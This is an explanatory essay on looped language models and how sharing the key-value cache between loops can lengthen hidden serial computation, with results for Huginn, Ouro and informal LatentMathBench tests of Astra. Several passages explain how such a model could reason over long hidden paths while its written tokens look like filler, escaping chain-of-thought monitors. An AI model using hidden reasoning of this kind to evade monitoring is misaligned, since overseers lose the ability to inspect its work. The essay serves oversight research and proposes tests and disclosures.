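Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and keeps a separate cache for each loop. Loop 3 at the newest token then reads only what loop 3 stored at earlier tokens. Information can move to the next loop at the same token, or to the same loop at a later token. It can return to an earlier loop only through a written token, which people can read. Between such returns, it passes through at most ten loops, whether the answer has one token or 1,000. The depths given earlier for looped models assume this kind of cache.

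Ten caches take up a lot of memory, and Geiping and colleagues tested a way for Huginn to use fewer. Each token gets a fixed number of slots, k, and loop i reads and writes slot i mod k (the remainder after dividing i by k). With ten loops and five slots, loops 1 and 6 share a slot, as do loops 2 and 7. Loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, so loop 1 of the next token reads an entry from loop 6.

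Information can now pass through loops 1 to 5 at the first token and into the keys and values that loop 6 stores. Loop 1 of the second token reads them, loops 1 to 5 process them further, and loop 6 stores the result for the third token. Each token before the last adds five loops to the path and the last adds all ten, so the path through a 1,000-token answer is 5,005 loops long. Geiping and colleagues write that such sharing creates "a computation that is deeper than the current number of recurrence steps".

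The effect depends on which way information moves between loops. These are the longest hidden paths for a model with ten loops per token:

| What a token receives from earlier tokens | Loops added per token | Longest path over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each loop reads entries from the same loop | 0 | 10 loops |
| Every loop reads entries from the first loop | 0 | 10 loops |
| Loops share five slots | 5 | 5,005 loops |
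| Every loop reads entries from the last loop | 9 | 9,001 loops |
| The first loop starts from the previous token's final state | 10 | 10,000 loops |

Caching only the first pass saves as much memory as caching only the last, but it leaves the cap in place. The parallel models of Yang and colleagues come close to this design. Each later loop reads the first loop's entries for the whole text and its own entries for the most recent 64 tokens. The models also pass each token's state to the next token, but only from one loop to the following one, so information never returns to an earlier loop.

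The cap also holds when a token stops looping early, if its last cache entries are reused for the loops it skipped, as *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes. Loop 7 of a later token might then read an entry from loop 4, but this adds no depth because the information still moves from an earlier loop to a later one.

### What Ouro and GLM-5.4 do

Ouro normally keeps a separate cache for each of its four loops, so its cap holds for the whole answer. But Zhu and colleagues also tested cheaper caches. They kept all four for the prompt, since sharing there cost more than ten points on GSM8K, and one for the tokens that the model generated:

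| Cache for generated tokens | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.92% | 82.40% |
| First loop only | 18.73% | 8.43% |
| Last loop only | 78.85% | 80.40% |
| Average of the four | 78.73% | 78.52% |

The first-loop cache keeps the cap, but it ruined the model's performance. The last-loop cache removes the cap, although it worked nearly as well as the full cache with a quarter of the memory. Loop 1 of each new token reads what loop 4 stored for earlier tokens, which adds three loops, or 72 layers, per generated token in the smaller Ouro model. After 1,000 tokens, the longest hidden path has 72,024 layers, compared with 96 for the full cache. This hidden path is longer than the 43,620-layer critical path in the dependent question tree, and none of its intermediate results have to appear in the text.

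Other researchers doubt that Ouro can share its cache safely. *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that in long answers, a version of this reuse kept only 60% of the full cache's accuracy in mathematics. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) tested a cache that keeps all four loops' entries for the most recent tokens but only the last loop's for older ones, including most of the prompt. The model finished 23 of 24 answers with the full cache, none with a window of 16 recent tokens, and two with a window of 64. Most of the unfinished answers became repetitive.

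GLM-5.4 takes the opposite approach. DonanımHaber reports that its second pass mostly reuses the first pass's entries. Information therefore goes only from the first pass to the second, so the hidden depth should stay at two passes however long the answer is. Outside researchers can check this once Z.ai releases the weights and inference code.

A small change in software can determine whether the cap holds for a whole answer. The method that Chen and colleagues use to loop finished models discards the entries from the individual passes and stores one entry per layer for later tokens. A setting determines whether that entry comes from the state before the loop or the state after it. The cap holds only if the entry comes from the state before the loop, even though the weights and the number of loops are the same either way.

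Developers have a strong reason to share caches between loops, because separate caches take up so much memory. According to *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models*, a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold only five texts of 16,000 tokens for the smaller Ouro model. But developers can also save memory while keeping a separate cache for each loop. *LoopKV* (2026) stores each loop's entries at lower precision, with more bits for the loops where errors do the most damage. For the larger Ouro model, this made generation 3.25 times as fast with texts of 8,000 tokens and 11 times as fast with 32,000, with no significant loss of accuracy. Developers can therefore keep the cap without using all the memory that looping would otherwise require.

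### Whether a model can use the longer path

A model must learn to use a long path for reasoning, and Huginn's results suggest that it did not. Geiping and colleagues ran it with 32 loops and only four cache slots, so that loop 1 read what loop 29 had stored for earlier tokens. Each token therefore added 28 loops to the hidden path, or about 28,000 over 1,000 tokens. The model scored 47.08% on GSM8K, compared with 46.63% with separate caches, a difference of about six questions. Starting each token from the previous token's final state left the score at 46.63%, although it reduced the number of loops needed for some kinds of question by one or two.

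Huginn had little chance to learn such reasoning. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the software runs loop 1 at every position, then loop 2 at every position, and so on. Loop 1 at the second token therefore runs before loop 6 at the first and cannot read its output. The longer path exists only when the model generates one token at a time.

Ouro has the same limitation, and one experiment shows how poorly it performs with the unfamiliar link. *Fold the Loop* (2026) replaced the entries that each loop reads from the prompt with those of the last loop, which reduced the smaller model's score on GSM8K from 78.8% to 6.6%. Replacing only the entries that loop 1 reads lowered the score by 72 points, while doing the same for loop 2 or loop 3 lowered it by less than three. Removing the prompt entries from loop 1 lowered the score by 54.6 points, so this model did worse when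 loop 1 read the last loop's entries than when it read no prompt entries.

However, a developer could train a model to use such links. *LoopKV* tested a model, Dory-4B, with a trained mode in which all loops read the fourth loop's entries. Reinforcement learning could also encourage a model to use the longer path, since the model generates its practice answers one token at a time and training could reward answers that benefited from that path. The results for Huginn and Ouro are therefore reassuring about models trained with separate caches, but provide little evidence about a model trained to share them.

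Even a well-trained model would need to write many tokens to use the extra depth, because each token adds only a few loops. A monitor could see that the answer was long but might not be able to tell what the model was working out, since the tokens could be filler or an ordinary discussion of something else. Korbak and colleagues' argument that long serial reasoning must pass through the chain of thought would no longer hold for such a model.

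### Tests of Astra without written reasoning

OpenAI has not described how Astra's cache works. Two sets of informal tests in autumn 2026 were meant to measure how much Astra can calculate without writing anything down. Rohan Subramani published the first, which used a system prompt that suppresses written reasoning. His post inspired the second, LatentMathBench, which uses the same prompt with much longer calculations.

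A typical LatentMathBench problem gives four variables starting values, such as a = 8 and b = 9, then lists about 20 operations, such as "b = b − d" and "c = d − b", most of which depend on earlier results. The prompt tells the model to work out each value as it processes the text, and a short note after each operation gives it some extra tokens to do so. The model must reply with only the final number. LatentMathBench checked that each model had used no reasoning tokens and measured how many operations the model could handle with a 50% success rate.

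Astra handled roughly four times as many as the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as many as GPT-4. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have no scores because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

The author then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing all the steps. This happened in long problems with only one variable, where multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. Two new versions removed the most obvious shortcuts. One consists only of swaps between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise exclusive or (XOR). These operations can produce any value, so the final number is harder to guess. Every model scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still handled about three times as many operations as any other model.

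These results make it likely that Astra can do more calculation without writing out the steps than earlier OpenAI models. They are much weaker evidence about why. One person ran the tests informally, and Astra differs from the other models in training and general ability, so it may simply have learned better methods for this kind of problem.

A model can also solve the version with swaps in little depth by combining the swaps in pairs, like the shuffles in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with small models. At the rate they measured, handling three times as many would take fewer than eight extra layers. Large language models may not learn this method as well, but a threefold gain doesn't necessarily mean three times the depth.

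Astra's sevenfold gain over GPT-4 also doesn't clearly conflict with OpenAI's statement that the two models' depths are within a factor of two. By the trend in the study mentioned earlier, a model with twice the depth could do tasks about six times as long. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but ordinary depth could plausibly account for much of Astra's lead.

Using LatentMathBench to detect cache sharing has a more basic problem. The prompt contains all the operations, and software normally processes a prompt the way it processes training text, running each loop at every position before starting the next. Loop 1 then reads entries from loop 1 throughout the prompt, even if the loops share slots. The longer path would exist only if OpenAI's software processed the prompt one token at a time or in short pieces, and it would grow once per piece. So Astra could share its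 cache between loops and gain nothing from it on this test, or do well without sharing.

The order of the operations also matters. The step counts in Subramani's tests were much lower, and one commenter suggested this was because his problems tend to put the innermost operation near the end. LatentMathBench puts it first, so a model can start calculating at earlier positions and pass partial results to later ones. An ordinary transformer can also do this, within the limit set by its layers, so the difference between the two tests isn't evidence of cache sharing.

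A better test would have the model write a fixed amount of meaningless text before answering. In a model with separate caches, more filler adds room for parallel work but almost no serial depth. With the sharing described above, each filler token would lengthen the hidden path. If the number of dependent steps the model could handle kept growing in proportion to the filler, on problems without a known shortcut, sharing would be a much more plausible explanation. The test wouldn't be conclusive on its own, because the model might still encode results in its choice of filler.

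### What OpenAI could disclose

Some readers of the LatentMathBench results thought OpenAI had already ruled out cache sharing. One replied that if OpenAI were using it, the company's statements about Astra's depth and its apparent denials of recurrence would border on outright lies. The commenter agreed that the jump in performance was striking.

The benchmark's author objected that "depth of the computation graph" could refer to a single token or to a whole answer. GPT-4 is probably an ordinary transformer, and if so, its hidden depth is about the same in both cases. A model that shares its cache between loops could have a hidden depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's for one token but hundreds of times greater over 1,000 tokens.

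The more natural reading rules out sharing hidden results between tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat producing an entire answer as one circuit, and a computation graph in the same sense would include every path through the cache. Korbak's denial that OpenAI had trained a recurrent model at frontier scale also counts against sharing, which would carry hidden results from token to token much as a recurrent network does. But both statements are short and informal, and neither mentions the cache.

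OpenAI could settle the question without publishing Astra's design. It would have to say whether any layer or loop can receive hidden vectors that a later layer or loop computed at an earlier token, either through the cache or as a starting state. The answer should cover both prompt processing and text generation, because Ouro's memory-saving cache works differently in each. It should also cover the settings used in training, in case Astra learned to use connections that are now switched off.

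A number would be easier for outside evaluators to check. OpenAI could report Astra's opaque serial depth, a measure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for whole answers of two lengths, such as 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. By the formula Sheffield and colleagues use to estimate this depth, a model that makes 88 layer passes per token has a depth of several thousand steps, and doubling the length of the text adds only 88. If the loops shared their cache, as Huginn's can, doubling the length would nearly double the depth.
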